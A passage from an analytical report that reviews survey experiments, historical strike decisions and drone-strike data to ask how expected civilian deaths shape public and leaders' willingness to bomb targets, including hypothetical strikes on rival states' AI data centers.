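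Hostility to outsiders also seems to matter in surveys about ordinary air strikes. According to Good Authority, support in the YouGov survey on strikes that kill civilians was 25% greater among people who most wanted to restrict immigration than among those with the opposite views. The difference between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 12%.

People are more willing to excuse soldiers they think are fighting for a just cause. In a survey by Sagan and Valentino, described in Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers*, respondents gave similar leeway to any soldiers they thought were on the just side, and less to soldiers whose country had started the war. Sagan had previously assumed that Americans were lenient towards American soldiers because of their shared nationality. If the finding holds for air strikes, persuading people that an attack is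 justified may increase the number of civilian deaths they will forgive.

### Israel, Ukraine, Russia and China

American attitudes are not unusual among rich democracies. *Kettles of Hawks*, a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, found Israelis the most hawkish and the French about as hawkish as Americans. Support for a strike still fell as expected civilian deaths rose, and was higher among people who favoured compatriots over foreigners or wanted retribution. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* describes another Israeli survey that found openness to nuclear use, even though its sample included Arab citizens, who tend to be more dovish.

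The best-known evidence from a country under invasion concerns deaths among its own people. In July 2022 Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon asked Ukrainians to choose between war strategies with different expected military and civilian deaths, risks of a Russian nuclear attack, and outcomes for Ukraine's territory and independence. *At Any Cost* reports that respondents strongly preferred strategies that kept the country whole and self-governing, even when many more Ukrainians would die. The survey didn't measure how many Russian civilians they would accept killing. It would be surprising, though, if people willing to accept so many deaths on their own side were much more careful to spare the invader's civilians. A population that saw a rival's AI as a threat to national survival might think the same way.

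For a strike on American data centers, the most relevant public would be China's or Russia's, but the evidence on both is poor. Lawfare reports that in experiments in China, the United States, Britain, France and Israel, a majority or near-majority would support their own government using nuclear weapons under some conditions. In 2023 Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco published a study of Russian attitudes to using nuclear weapons in a conflict with NATO. Support for nuclear use is a separate question from how fifty or five hundred foreign civilian deaths would affect support for a conventional strike.

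Nobody seems to have surveyed people in China or Russia about bombing an American data center, let alone varied the death toll. Such a survey would be hard to interpret, because respondents in either country may hesitate to tell a stranger that they oppose something their government wants to do, so support could look stronger than it is. Until someone runs one, it is a guess that the Chinese public reacts to foreign deaths as Americans do.

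The publics of other countries matter too, because their anger is one of the consequences of a strike. Their reaction seems to depend on whether the attacker is an ally or partner. In four experiments in the United States and India described in The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, people supported a nuclear strike by an ally or partner as much as one by their own country. In one of them, Americans supported a nuclear attack on Iran no less when Israel carried it out than when the United States did. They were less supportive of nuclear use by countries that were not allies or partners. A state that bombs a data center might therefore face more outrage from people who already disliked it than from its allies.

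### Reactions to deaths in real wars

*Misfortunes of War*, a 2006 RAND study by Eric Larson and Bogdan Savych, used news coverage and polls to look for casualty aversion in actual wars. It found that the muted reaction to the Amiriyah bombing was typical. American support for the wars also hardly changed after an attack on a refugee convoy in Kosovo in 1999 and an explosion at a Baghdad market in 2003. Most Americans continued to believe that their armed forces were trying to avoid killing civilians, and that belief was correlated with support for the war.

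If people judge the effort to spare civilians more than the result, a careful casualty estimate can stop or soften a strike, but it also gives the government a defense when a strike kills fifty people. An attacker who bombed a remote data center at night, after publishing a warning, would easily look careful.

Americans and Israelis reacted quite differently to the deaths in Gaza. According to Gallup, American approval of Israel's military action there fell from 50% in November 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 32% in July 2025. In a Pew survey in spring 2024, when Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 30,000 dead, 39% of Israelis thought their country's response to Hamas was about right, 34% thought it had not gone far enough and only 19% thought it had gone too far.

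Israel had just suffered the attack of 7 October, its soldiers were fighting and hostages were still in Gaza. Most Americans had no such stake in the war. The 18-point fall in American approval is large, and it suggests that months of pictures of the dead can reduce support in a way that a paragraph in a survey cannot. But Americans were also reacting to hunger in Gaza, arguments over arms supplies and the conduct of Israel's government, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the deaths alone. Approval also split by party, with 71% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats approving in July 2025.

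The war with Iran that began in February 2026 involves the same two countries as Sagan and Valentino's scenario, but it doesn't test their result. No Iranian attack had killed 10,000 Americans, and Washington didn't ask the public to choose between destroying a city and losing 20,000 soldiers. National polls can't easily separate anger over the deaths at the school in Minab from views about American losses, the economy or Trump. To isolate the effect of those deaths, researchers would have had to tell randomly chosen people about them and compare their answers with everyone else's. There seems to be no public experiment of that kind.

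### A strike presented as stopping a dangerous AI project

A leader who bombed a rival's data center could not tell the public that killing civilians would save soldiers, as in the Iran story, because there would be no ground war. In the closest version of that story, Slovic's team didn't mention expected American deaths, and about one person in seven preferred the nuclear strike. A conventional raid that killed a few dozen people would surely be more popular, if only because it wouldn't break the tradition against using nuclear weapons.

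The leader would instead have to argue that the AI itself threatened the nation, and people would have to take that on trust. Anyone can see why a sunken warship matters, but the case that an AI is dangerous when it hasn't yet harmed anyone depends on classified intelligence and on experts who disagree. American voters who remember that nobody found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq might be hard to convince.

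The attack would also be preventive, with no earlier aggression to avenge. In War on the Rocks, Christopher Preble, then of the Cato Institute, suggested that Americans willing to kill on a huge scale in retaliation might be less willing if the United States struck first. Sagan, Valentino and Alida Haworth later tested something close to this by asking Americans about a preventive attack on North Korea. Most didn't want one, but a large minority did, and support for a nuclear strike did not change significantly when expected North Korean deaths rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million. It seems that the lack of provocation removed most of the support for an attack and that the number of deaths had very little effect.

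That result weakens the idea that people living near a data center protect it because foreign voters would object to killing them. If the data center were in a desert instead of a suburb, an attack would be expected to kill fewer people but would still be preventive. Voters who oppose preventive war would still object, and most of those who favour it would apparently have tolerated the deaths in the suburb.

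Blame could raise or lower public acceptance of civilian deaths. An engineer who trains a dangerous system is easier to blame than a family living next door. At a remote site, nearly all of the dead would be such workers. Near a city, many would be residents, though the Iran study suggests that dislike of a country can be enough for people to blame them too. In both cases the deaths would be a side effect, whereas the bomb in the Iran study's story was aimed at the people of a city. Roblin's experiments suggest that the public excuses unintended deaths more readily.

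Putting data centers in remote places could affect public opinion more if people compared a strike on one with a deadlier strike. After respondents had given their first answers, Slovic's team offered them all a choice between the ground war, a nuclear strike killing 100,000 and one killing 2 million. Among those who had at first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. One respondent compared the smaller bomb to "a bargain". A twentyfold cut in deaths raised support by 12 points when people saw the deadlier plan first, but by only four points when separate groups each judged one plan. A government could use this effect by revealing that it had rejected a strike on a data center in a city and chosen one in the desert.

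A less violent alternative would probably reduce public support for bombing. If people knew that a cyberattack could delay the same project without killing anyone, the bomb would look like the extreme option. The open-ended answers that Carpenter and Montgomery collected suggest that many people would ask about alternatives unprompted. The attacker would therefore want to show that it had already tried sabotage and failed.

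Leaders may also be able to persuade their supporters to accept more deaths. In a 2020 survey reported in *Killing Machines* (2025), conservatives were more inclined than others to disregard the laws of war, and real video clips of Trump could widen the gap. Summaries of political allies' opinions had no effect in Petrova's research, possibly because, unlike the clips, they contained no argument or familiar face.

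The attacker might also benefit if its public saw little news of the deaths. Americans turned against the war in Gaza over many months of coverage, whereas a raid on a data center might last a single night. The data center's owner would have a strong reason to publish the names and photographs of the dead, but a government that controls the press, as China's does, could keep them out of the news at home.

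## What leaders did when told how many civilians would die

If voters will forgive a leader for killing many foreign civilians, restraint depends on how the leader responds to the estimated death toll. A few such decisions are public, mostly because they came out in an inquiry, an interview or a boast.

### Four chances to kill Osama bin Laden

After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998, President Bill Clinton fired cruise missiles at its camps in Afghanistan but missed Osama bin Laden. Over the next ten months, the administration considered striking him four more times and held back each time. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 2001 attacks, interviewed the people involved and read their notes.

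On 20 December 1998, intelligence indicated that bin Laden would spend the night in a house in Kandahar that was part of the governor's residence. Gary Schroen, the CIA's senior officer in the field, urged Washington to "hit him tonight". General Anthony Zinni, then head of Central Command, predicted that cruise missiles would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders and damage a nearby mosque. The senior intelligence officer on the Joint Staff estimated half as many casualties and no damage to the mosque. Clinton's top security advisers decided not to recommend a strike.

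They later gave different reasons. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, wrote within weeks that they had thought the intelligence had about an even chance of being right and feared that the missiles might kill or hurt some 300 people. George Tenet, the CIA director, remembered doubts about the source and concern for the mosque. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit remembered Tenet saying that several hours had passed since the last sighting, which had convinced everyone that the missiles would probably miss.

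Under the rule for when a state strikes, a low chance of success (p) and high civilian casualties (D) both count against attacking. If the chance of success was about half, killing bin Laden would have taken two such strikes on average, causing at least 400 casualties by Zinni's figures or about 200 by the Joint Staff's. As it turned out, bin Laden left his room unexpectedly, so the missiles would have hit only the neighbours.

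The head of the bin Laden unit was furious, and complained that the principals had not been so sensitive when they decided to bomb Iraq, a campaign that had begun four days earlier. He had a point, but the president had publicly committed to the Iraq campaign, and it didn't depend on one man staying in one room.

In February 1999 the CIA found bin Laden near a desert hunting camp, where missiles would endanger far fewer bystanders. The military prepared to fire, but an official aircraft of the United Arab Emirates was beside the camp, and policymakers feared killing an Emirati prince. Clarke told the Commission that the intelligence was dubious and that the CIA seemed to be proposing an attack on America's best counterterrorism ally in the Gulf. Bin Laden moved on. The desert location had removed most of the risk to ordinary civilians, but the United States didn't strike because a few Emirati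 deaths would have done it great political harm. That harm belongs in R, the cost of political reaction, more than in the casualty weight.

The best opportunity to strike bin Laden came in Kandahar that May, when several reports gave his location over five days and nights. A senior officer called it "a fat pitch, a home run". CIA staff heard from their managers that the military doubted the intelligence and worried about civilian casualties. But the officer recalled that the Pentagon had been willing, and that the strike did not go ahead because Tenet put the chance that the intelligence was right at 50-50. The United States had also just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of bad intelligence, which the Commission thinks may have made officials more cautious.

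The clearest written record of such an estimate is a handwritten note from June 1999 by Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser. He wrote that 7 to 11 families lived at Tarnak Farms, one of bin Laden's bases, which could mean 60 to 65 casualties. Berger wasn't writing for the public, so he had little reason to pretend to care. But he also wrote that a strike might have only a "slight impact" on bin Laden and "if he responds, we're blamed". The note doesn't show whether Berger would have favoured the strike if the families had lived elsewhere.

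The Commission judged that fear of collateral damage was an important factor in the December decision. That fear also led the Pentagon to look for a safer weapon, and officers drew up plans to use a gunship that could aim more precisely than a salvo of missiles. The gunship would have needed rescue teams and nearby bases, which required a wider deal with Pakistan or another neighbour. Nobody proposed such a deal, and the administration never sent the aircraft.

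### Israel's smaller bomb

Israel faced a similar choice in Gaza and resolved it by using a different weapon. Its thinking began with the case of Salah Shehada, a senior Hamas commander whom it held responsible for more than 200 deaths. *Do Targeted Killings Work?* (Byman, 2006) reports that Israeli officials first demanded that the Palestinian Authority arrest him. They then called off eight attempts to kill him because they believed his daughter was with him, according to Brookings. On 22 July 2002, an F-16 dropped a one-ton bomb on his apartment building, killing Shehada, his daughter, eight other children and five other civilians.

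Israeli officials said Prime Minister Ariel Sharon would have postponed the attack had he known innocent people were nearby, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Protein Wisdom's blog post *Ha-mass Murder?*. An Israeli commission of inquiry later also blamed faulty intelligence. If they were right, the deaths resulted from a failure of prediction, and the earlier postponements show that a better estimate might have prevented them. Sharon had initially called the strike one of Israel's "greatest successes". After foreign governments condemned it, the Israeli president, the foreign minister and several military officials called the choice of bomb a mistake, according to Time.

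General Amos Yadlin, then a senior officer, began working on ethical guidelines with a philosopher. They also asked a mathematician for a formula to determine how many civilian deaths were acceptable per dead terrorist, according to The New York Sun's *Israel Faces ‘Tragic Dilemma’ Over Targeted Killing*. The formula would have expressed the weight given to civilian deaths as a number, or at least as a ratio to the value of the target.

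On 6 September 2003, eight Hamas leaders, including the group's founder, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, met for lunch at a house in a crowded part of Gaza. The American Spectator's *Israel's Debate Over Targeted Killings* quotes a Washington Post account in which the air force chief advised that a half-ton bomb wouldn't be enough and that a one-ton bomb would blow out the neighbouring apartment building, home to dozens of families. Avi Dichter, head of the Shin Bet security agency, wanted to use the one-ton bomb, but Moshe Yaalon, the military chief of staff, wanted to abort. They argued for hours, and the defense minister, Shaul Mofaz, sided with Yaalon.

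Someone then noticed that the curtains on the top floor were closed, which suggested that the meeting was there. Sharon and Mofaz approved a quarter-ton bomb that would destroy only that floor. The leaders were on a lower floor and escaped. Yassin and 14 others were lightly injured, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, September 6, 2003*.

This is the strongest evidence that an estimate changed a decision. Everyone agreed that the target was extremely valuable, so without the families next door Yaalon would have had little reason to object. The government gave up much of its chance of success to spare them. The Forward's *Hawks and Doves* reports that Yaalon also argued that the army had to consider Israeli public support and international legitimacy, and asked how commanders could look their pilots in the eye if they killed innocent people. Military sources told Israel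 National News at the time that they didn't want to repeat the Shehada strike, which had drawn strong international criticism.

The restraint lasted four days. Suicide bombers struck Israel on 9 September, and the next day the air force dropped a half-ton bomb on the home of another Hamas leader, Mahmoud al-Zahar. It killed three people, wounded 26 and destroyed the building next door, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, September 10, 2003*. The following spring, a bombing in Ashdod killed ten Israelis and the government decided almost immediately to kill Yassin, The Forward's *Israelis Back Strike, Brace for Bombers* reports. This time it succeeded. No estimate of expected civilian deaths seems to be public for either strike. Three years later Yaalon said he still wasn't sure he had been right about the lunch.

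### Baghdad after the Amiriyah shelter

Deaths that nobody predicted can also change what leaders do. When American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter on 13 February 1991, planners believed it was a military command centre, so any estimate of civilian deaths would have been low. Iraq put the dead at 407, according to RFE/RL (2001). General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked his staff what value there was in "making the rubble bounce" and ordered a review of the bombing of Baghdad. He and other officials in Washington then cut back the raids because they thought the harm to civilians outweighed any military benefit, according to *Baghdad*, by the military analyst Arkin (1997).

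The cut looks smaller in Arkin's own figures, which cover the bombs dropped on Baghdad by F-117 stealth aircraft, the only planes sent over the city centre.

| Period in 1991 | Days | Days with bombs | Bombs | Bombs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January to 12 February | 27 | 17 | 127 | 4.7 |
| 13 February | 1 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 14 to 28 February | 15 | 6 | 84 | 5.6 |

The aircraft bombed on fewer nights after the shelter was hit but dropped slightly more bombs per day on average. More bombing was planned, but pilots abandoned 35 strikes on 26 February. Of the 84 bombs, 25 fell on an airfield and 21 on the ruling party's empty headquarters, on the last day of the war. Powell's review seems to have pushed the bombing towards places with few people, and it spared the city for several nights in a row.

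Powell reacted to deaths he could see on television. Cruise missiles had cut off Baghdad's electricity on the first night, which damaged the water supply and other services for the whole population. The indirect deaths were easier to foresee than those in the shelter, but they do not seem to have prompted a comparable review during the war. *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* (Gellman, 1991) reports that Pentagon officials acknowledged the severe effect on civilians more readily after the war.

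### The strike on Iran that Trump called off

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone. US forces prepared to strike three Iranian sites that night, but Trump called off the attack. He tweeted the next morning that a general had answered 150 when he asked how many people would die, and that he had stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand because it was "not proportionate".

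Trump's account of calling off a strike on Iran over the expected death toll has problems. He told NBC that he hadn't given final approval and that no planes were in the air, according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). *Trump says he stopped Iran strike with just 10 minutes to spare* (Margolin, Santucci and Faulders, 2019) describes other reports that he ordered the strike and reversed himself once it was under way. Mother Jones (2019) doubted that a president would first hear a casualty estimate ten minutes before an attack. Shear, Cooper and Schmitt couldn't explain the timing in *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was ‘Not Proportionate’*.

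The New York Times later cited an official who said the figure of 150 came from Pentagon lawyers drafting a worst case, who hadn't considered whether the strike would come in the daytime or, as the military planned, before dawn, when fewer people might be at the sites. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, tells a similar story in his 2020 memoir, in which a White House lawyer took the number to Trump at the last moment. Bolton had wanted the strike and was angry that it was cancelled, so he had a motive to belittle the figure. If he and the official are right, Trump cancelled the attack over an estimate that, like the one for the invented warehouse, might have been much lower if it had assumed a night-time strike.

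It is also doubtful that the 150 were civilians. The planned targets were reportedly radar and missile sites, where most of the people would have been soldiers. Trump spoke of "150 people" and never said who they were.

He had several other reasons to hold back. Fortune (2019) notes his long opposition to a war in the Middle East, and TribLive describes isolationist instincts that clashed with his aides' hostility to Iran. The Times also reported that the television host Tucker Carlson had warned him that a war could cost him re-election. He also had alternatives. The United States imposed new sanctions and, according to press reports, carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers that same night.

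### Leaders who went ahead

Leaders rarely announce the estimates of civilian deaths they have accepted, so these cases usually become known through leaks. The exception is Rumsfeld's approval of high-casualty strikes on Iraq in 2003, which the air commander made public.

Since 2023 nearly all the documented cases have been Israeli. Officers told the New York Times about strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the army had authorised killing about 300 civilians to hit Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's brigade in central Gaza, on 17 October 2023. Abraham's source was anonymous, and the Israeli military disputed his wider account. No estimate that reached Trump before the strikes on Iran in 2026 appears to be public. The private messages in which his senior officials discussed bombing Yemen in March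 2025, which The Atlantic published, contain no estimate of civilian deaths.

| Decision | Number predicted | Choice | Other reasons on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad, after 13 February 1991 | None known; 407 had already died, according to Iraq | Review, fewer nights of bombing | Few military gains left |
| Kandahar, December 1998 | About 100 to 300 killed or wounded | No strike | Doubtful intelligence, hours since last sighting, a mosque |
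| Desert camp, February 1999 | No number; low | No strike | Emirati officials nearby, doubtful intelligence |
| Kandahar, May 1999 | No number | No strike | 50-50 intelligence, the Belgrade embassy error |
| Tarnak Farms, June 1999 | 60 to 65 casualties | No strike | "Slight impact", fear of blame |
| Iraq, 2003 | Over 30 for each strike | All of more than 50 approved | Speed of the invasion |
| Hamas leaders in Gaza, 6 September 2003 | Dozens of families next door, if hit with a one-ton bomb | Quarter-ton bomb | Public support, legitimacy, criticism of the Shehada strike |
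| Iran, June 2019 | 150 people, perhaps mostly soldiers | Cancelled | Dislike of war, election, sanctions and cyberattack available |
| Senior Hamas leaders, from October 2023 | More than 100 in several strikes | Approved | War after the 7 October attack |
| Ayman Nofal, October 2023 | About 300 | Approved | The same |

### Was the number the reason?

In every refusal in the table, there was also a reason other than casualties not to strike. It is therefore hard to say that the casualty estimate was decisive, except perhaps in Gaza in 2003, where it changed the choice of bomb but didn't stop the attack. If no civilian deaths had been expected, Trump might still have cancelled because he didn't want a war. In December 1998 the principals would still have doubted the source, although firing missiles would have been less of a gamble with no civilians at risk.

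Predicted deaths may have mattered most when the benefit of a strike was already close to its other costs. Under the rule, if pB − C − R is just above zero, the break-even number of deaths is tiny, and even a handful of expected deaths will stop the strike. The same leader will strike despite hundreds of expected deaths if the benefit is large enough. A refusal when the margin is small is caused by the predicted deaths, but it is weak evidence of how much the leader cares about civilians.

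Leaders can also use expected civilian deaths as a respectable excuse for holding back. A president who says he backed down from a confrontation to save 150 lives looks humane, whereas admitting he was afraid of a war would make him look weak. J. Weekly reports that Shimon Peres, Israel's foreign minister, told CNN that Israel had postponed killing Shehada eight times to avoid harming civilians. He said this while apologising for the bomb that did kill civilians, which doesn't mean the claim was false but explains why he made it then.

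The public learns of a cancelled strike only when someone discloses it. The cancelled strike on bin Laden in December 1998 is known because he went on to kill nearly 3,000 people and a commission with legal powers investigated why nobody had stopped him. Yaalon told The Washington Institute in 2005 that Israel had often declined to attack terrorist leaders in densely populated areas over the previous five years, but the details of very few of those decisions are public. Missing cases like these make leaders look less restrained than they were, while officials who explain a known refusal tend to exaggerate how much concern for civilians influenced them, and nobody can say which bias is larger.

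Yaalon also said that declining to strike often led to more attacks and more Israeli deaths. If so, refusing to strike doesn't necessarily reduce deaths overall, and leaders who had seen this happen once may have been less willing to refuse again.

### States that killed civilians deliberately

Case studies can't show how often leaders behave this way, so some political scientists have compared many wars. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Alexander Downes examined interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 to see which states adopted "civilian victimization", a strategy of deliberately killing civilians or of using force so indiscriminately that it kills them in large numbers. It includes bombing cities and starving a population with a blockade.

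Downes found two main reasons why states targeted civilians. They did so in long, costly wars of attrition, when they were desperate to win and to stop losing their own soldiers, and when they wanted to annex land and regarded the people living there as a threat. Democracies were no more restrained than other states, and in wars of attrition they were more likely to target civilians. He argues that elected leaders have more to fear from voters whose sons are being killed. This would fit the Iran survey experiment, in which many Americans preferred killing 100,000 civilians to losing 20,000 soldiers.

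In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco tested whether the laws of war work by comparing how many civilians states killed intentionally in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than states that hadn't, even if the signatories were democracies or both sides had signed. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or against guerrillas, and when their war aims were expansive. Regime type made no clear difference.

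Both studies link desperation and long wars to the killing of civilians, and neither finds that democracy protects foreign civilians. They disagree on whether democracies behave worse than other states in wars of attrition, perhaps because they use different measures and cover different periods. Few democracies have fought such wars, and much of the evidence comes from Britain and the United States in the two world wars. Estimates of civilian deaths in older wars are also poor. Killing civilians could help prolong wars by making the victims fight harder, though Downes's historical cases suggest that frustration with the war usually came first.

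Neither study measures the number this report follows, which is the civilian toll an attacker expects as a side effect. Someone who bombs a city to break its people's will wants them to suffer, so λ in the rule is negative and a higher predicted toll makes the attack more attractive. In the Second World War the American air force began with daylight raids on factories, and by 1945 it was burning Japanese cities. The findings do show that the value leaders put on enemy civilians' lives can fall to zero or below within one war and under the same government.

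### Advisers, officers and voters

Leaders receive predictions through advisers, and in these cases neither soldiers nor civilian officials were consistently more cautious. General Zinni, who was responsible for the region, gave the highest estimate for Kandahar, while CIA officers in the field wanted to fire. Zinni had to deal with the neighbouring governments afterwards, and he told the Commission that it was easy to take the shot from Washington but "we had to live there". In Israel the army chief opposed the heavy bomb, while Dichter, the head of the security agency, wanted it. Dichter's job was to stop bombings in Israel, and he presumably expected to answer for the next one.

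In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and academic experts in law and ethics how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given military gain in hypothetical attacks. The respondents' answers varied widely. When a leader asks whether a strike is proportionate, the answer may therefore depend largely on which advisers they ask.

The evidence from wargames mostly concerns nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines declassified records of political-military games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that people given responsibility, even in a game, hold back more than the public does in surveys. Fear of retaliation, doubts about military usefulness and concern for America's reputation could all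 explain their reluctance, so it doesn't show how much they valued enemy civilians' lives. No wargame seems to have varied only the expected civilian toll of a conventional strike and recorded what senior players did, although such a game would be fairly cheap to run.

There is better evidence that voters influence politicians. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave members of the Israeli parliament a description of a military crisis and randomly varied what it said about public opinion (*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, 2020). They report that the politicians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and expected serious consequences for defying the public. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found in 2022 that information about public opinion also shifted the views of members of the British parliament on a military deployment.

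These two experiments fill a gap, because surveys of voters alone can't show that politicians respond to public opinion. But neither experiment varied civilian deaths. A predicted toll affects a leader's decision through public reaction, and even large differences in expected deaths shift public support only modestly. Public opinion could also weaken restraint. After a massacre of its own citizens, a public may demand a strike, and a responsive politician will then accept more foreign deaths.

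### When the casualty weight is high

Leaders gave predicted deaths the most weight when their aims were limited. Trump was responding to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and 150 deaths seemed out of proportion to that. Leaders also gave deaths more weight when they had another way to get what they wanted. In 2011 Barack Obama sent commandos to bin Laden's house in Pakistan instead of bombing it, partly to spare the neighbours and partly to be certain whom he had killed. In February 2022 Joe Biden sent commandos into Syria after the leader of Islamic State, and said he had accepted a greater risk to American troops because the man had surrounded himself with families. Accepting that risk is good evidence that Biden gave real weight to civilian deaths.

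Refusing a strike was easier when leaders could wait. Israel could postpone killing Shehada eight times because it expected another chance. It did not expect the whole Hamas leadership to gather for lunch again, yet Yaalon prevailed, so being able to wait isn't the whole explanation. The principals who passed up the Kandahar strike in December 1998 also thought they might find bin Laden again, and they did.

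These conditions affect the benefit of striking now at least as much as they affect the weight a leader gives to civilian deaths. If the leader could impose sanctions instead, or will have another chance to strike next month, striking today is worth less. The leader will then accept fewer expected civilian deaths, even if their concern for civilians hasn't changed. Outsiders see only the refusal, so they can easily attribute it to concern for civilians when the strike offered little benefit.

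Israel's conduct after 7 October 2023 is the best recent evidence that the weight leaders give to civilian lives can collapse. A brigade commander's value as a target could explain why Israel approved about 300 deaths to kill him, but that explanation is much weaker for the order that let mid-ranking officers risk 20 civilians for the lowest-ranking fighter. An ordinary gunman may have become a somewhat more valuable target once the war began, but hardly by enough to explain why the lives of 20 neighbours, which had mattered a good deal the day before, no longer prevented a strike. Downes and Valentino's team found that states usually stopped sparing civilians after long and bloody fighting. Israel's conduct suggests that a single shock can have the same effect if leaders believe the country's survival is at stake.

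## Whether force is used more when fewer civilians are at risk

Each of those leaders faced one predicted death toll, so their decisions can't show what they would have done if fewer people had been in danger. Building AI data centers in remote places would put fewer people in danger, but no state has yet had to choose between bombing a rival's data center in a city and one in a desert. States have faced similar choices, though, when drones and precise weapons lowered the number of civilians at risk, when enemies raised it by putting civilians beside a target, and when attackers lowered it by giving a warning or waiting until night.

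### Why drones might make force easier to choose

For much of the last century, air forces had to choose between protecting their crews and sparing people on the ground, because pilots who flew low aimed better but were easier to shoot down. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that armed drones have largely removed this trade-off. They distinguish a weapon's "selectivity", its ability to hit one building or person without hurting people nearby, from "pilot invulnerability", the safety of whoever operates it. Drones provide both, because they can circle a house for hours until the neighbours leave, and their pilots may be thousands of miles away.

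Drones could lead to more wars, for a reason that Walsh and Schulzke take from bargaining theory. Two states in a dispute can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, because both lose by fighting. If one of them expects to lose little, it will turn down settlements that it would once have accepted. Nuclear weapons may have prevented wars by making them ruinous, and drones could make wars more likely by making them less damaging to the states that use them. According to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama similarly feared that Americans would end up with a president who could fight endless wars around the world, "a lot of them covert, without any accountability or democratic debate".

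A drone changes at least three terms in the rule for when a state strikes. It lowers C because no pilot can die, lowers D because the operator can wait for bystanders to leave, and raises p because the operator can check that the target is still there. So if states strike more often once they have drones, the fall in expected civilian deaths may explain little of the increase. Moving a data center to a desert would lower D but would not protect the attacker's pilots.

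The origin of the armed drone shows how hard it is to separate these terms. In 2000 the CIA flew unarmed Predator drones over Afghanistan to look for bin Laden, planning to use a cruise missile if it found him. Walsh and Schulzke report that it found a man who matched his description, but nobody ordered an attack. A missile would have had to fly hundreds of miles, and in that time he could have left or bystanders could have walked in. The CIA then asked to put missiles on the drones. A shorter delay would make a strike safer for bystanders and more likely to succeed, so the CIA would presumably have wanted armed drones even if it had not cared about bystanders.

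### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The United States had armed drones by 2001 but rarely used them in Pakistan until 2008. Before then, it struck only when it had located a particular militant leader. In 2008 it began to allow strikes on unnamed groups of men who behaved like militants, as long as no civilians were nearby. From early 2012, new procedures made it harder to strike where civilians might be hurt. These dates come from Walsh and Schulzke.

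| Year | Strikes in Pakistan | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | Named leaders only |
| 2007 | 4 | Named leaders only |
| 2008 | 34 | Unnamed groups allowed during the year |
| 2009 | 53 | Unnamed groups allowed |
| 2010 | 119 | Unnamed groups allowed |
| 2011 | 73 | Unnamed groups allowed |
| 2012 | 48 | Stricter procedures to protect civilians |

Strikes rose thirtyfold between 2007 and 2010, mainly, it seems, because many more people had become targets. The new targets may also have been easier to hit without killing bystanders, since a group of armed men on a mountain track may have nobody near them, while a named leader at home has family and neighbours nearby.

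But some of this safety came from how officials counted. Walsh and Schulzke quote an American official who was bothered that colleagues assumed seven dead men must all have been militants. If staff treat every man in a group as a militant, the expected number of civilian deaths is zero by definition, and the restraint disappears even if everyone cares about civilians as much as before. An attacker could do the same with a data center by classifying everyone who works there as part of a weapons project.

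Strikes fell after 2010, and Walsh and Schulzke link the fall to the stricter rules. But the fall began in 2011, before the procedures of early 2012, and relations between the United States and Pakistan were terrible that year. After American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post in November, the CIA stopped its strikes for nearly two months. If Raman and colleagues are right that civilian deaths dropped under the stricter standard without a similar change in the number of strikes, officials mostly found safer moments to strike rather than giving up on the targets.

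An attacker would probably also care less about the people around a data center than US strikes in Pakistan suggest. The United States had a long list of militants to target, so it could call off a strike that endangered civilians and wait for a better opportunity or pursue someone else. A state that feared one rival's AI project would have few other targets.

### Drones, troops and the weather

In a series of survey experiments, Walsh and Schulzke found that both Democrats and Republicans preferred drone strikes to sending ground troops, although Democrats were less willing to use force overall. This seems to support Obama's worry, but the experiments have the problem that McDonald and Walsh (the same Walsh) warned of, since people may picture a long occupation when they read about troops and one car on an empty road when they read about drones.

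The two researchers repeated the comparison with a story in which the weather determined whether the military used drones or troops, so that readers would have no reason to infer anything about the mission from the weapon. Cloud cover is unrelated to a target's importance or the enemy's strength. In this version, the difference in support between using drones and using troops disappeared.

A survey that finds no difference is a serious problem for the claim that safe weapons make voters more supportive of war, but it doesn't disprove the claim, because it can't rule out a small difference. Presidents also usually choose weapons for reasons other than the weather. If voters see a drone as a sign of a small, safe operation, they may support drone strikes more in practice, whether or not they are right.

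The result also provides little evidence of how the risk to foreign civilians affects support. The main difference between drones and troops is the danger to American soldiers, and the weather experiment suggests that removing this danger did not by itself raise support. The best evidence on foreign civilian deaths still comes from the experiments that varied the civilian toll directly, in which support fell modestly as the toll rose.

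Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of remote siting. A data center's location, like the weather, is outside the attacker's control, whereas the choice of weapon is not. But participants may still infer a site's purpose from its location, because a huge building in a desert sounds like a secret military project and one beside a shopping centre sounds like an ordinary business. In a good experiment, researchers would tell participants that the price of electricity decided the location, so that suspicion of the site isn't mixed up with their reaction to the death toll.

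### Drone strikes around the world

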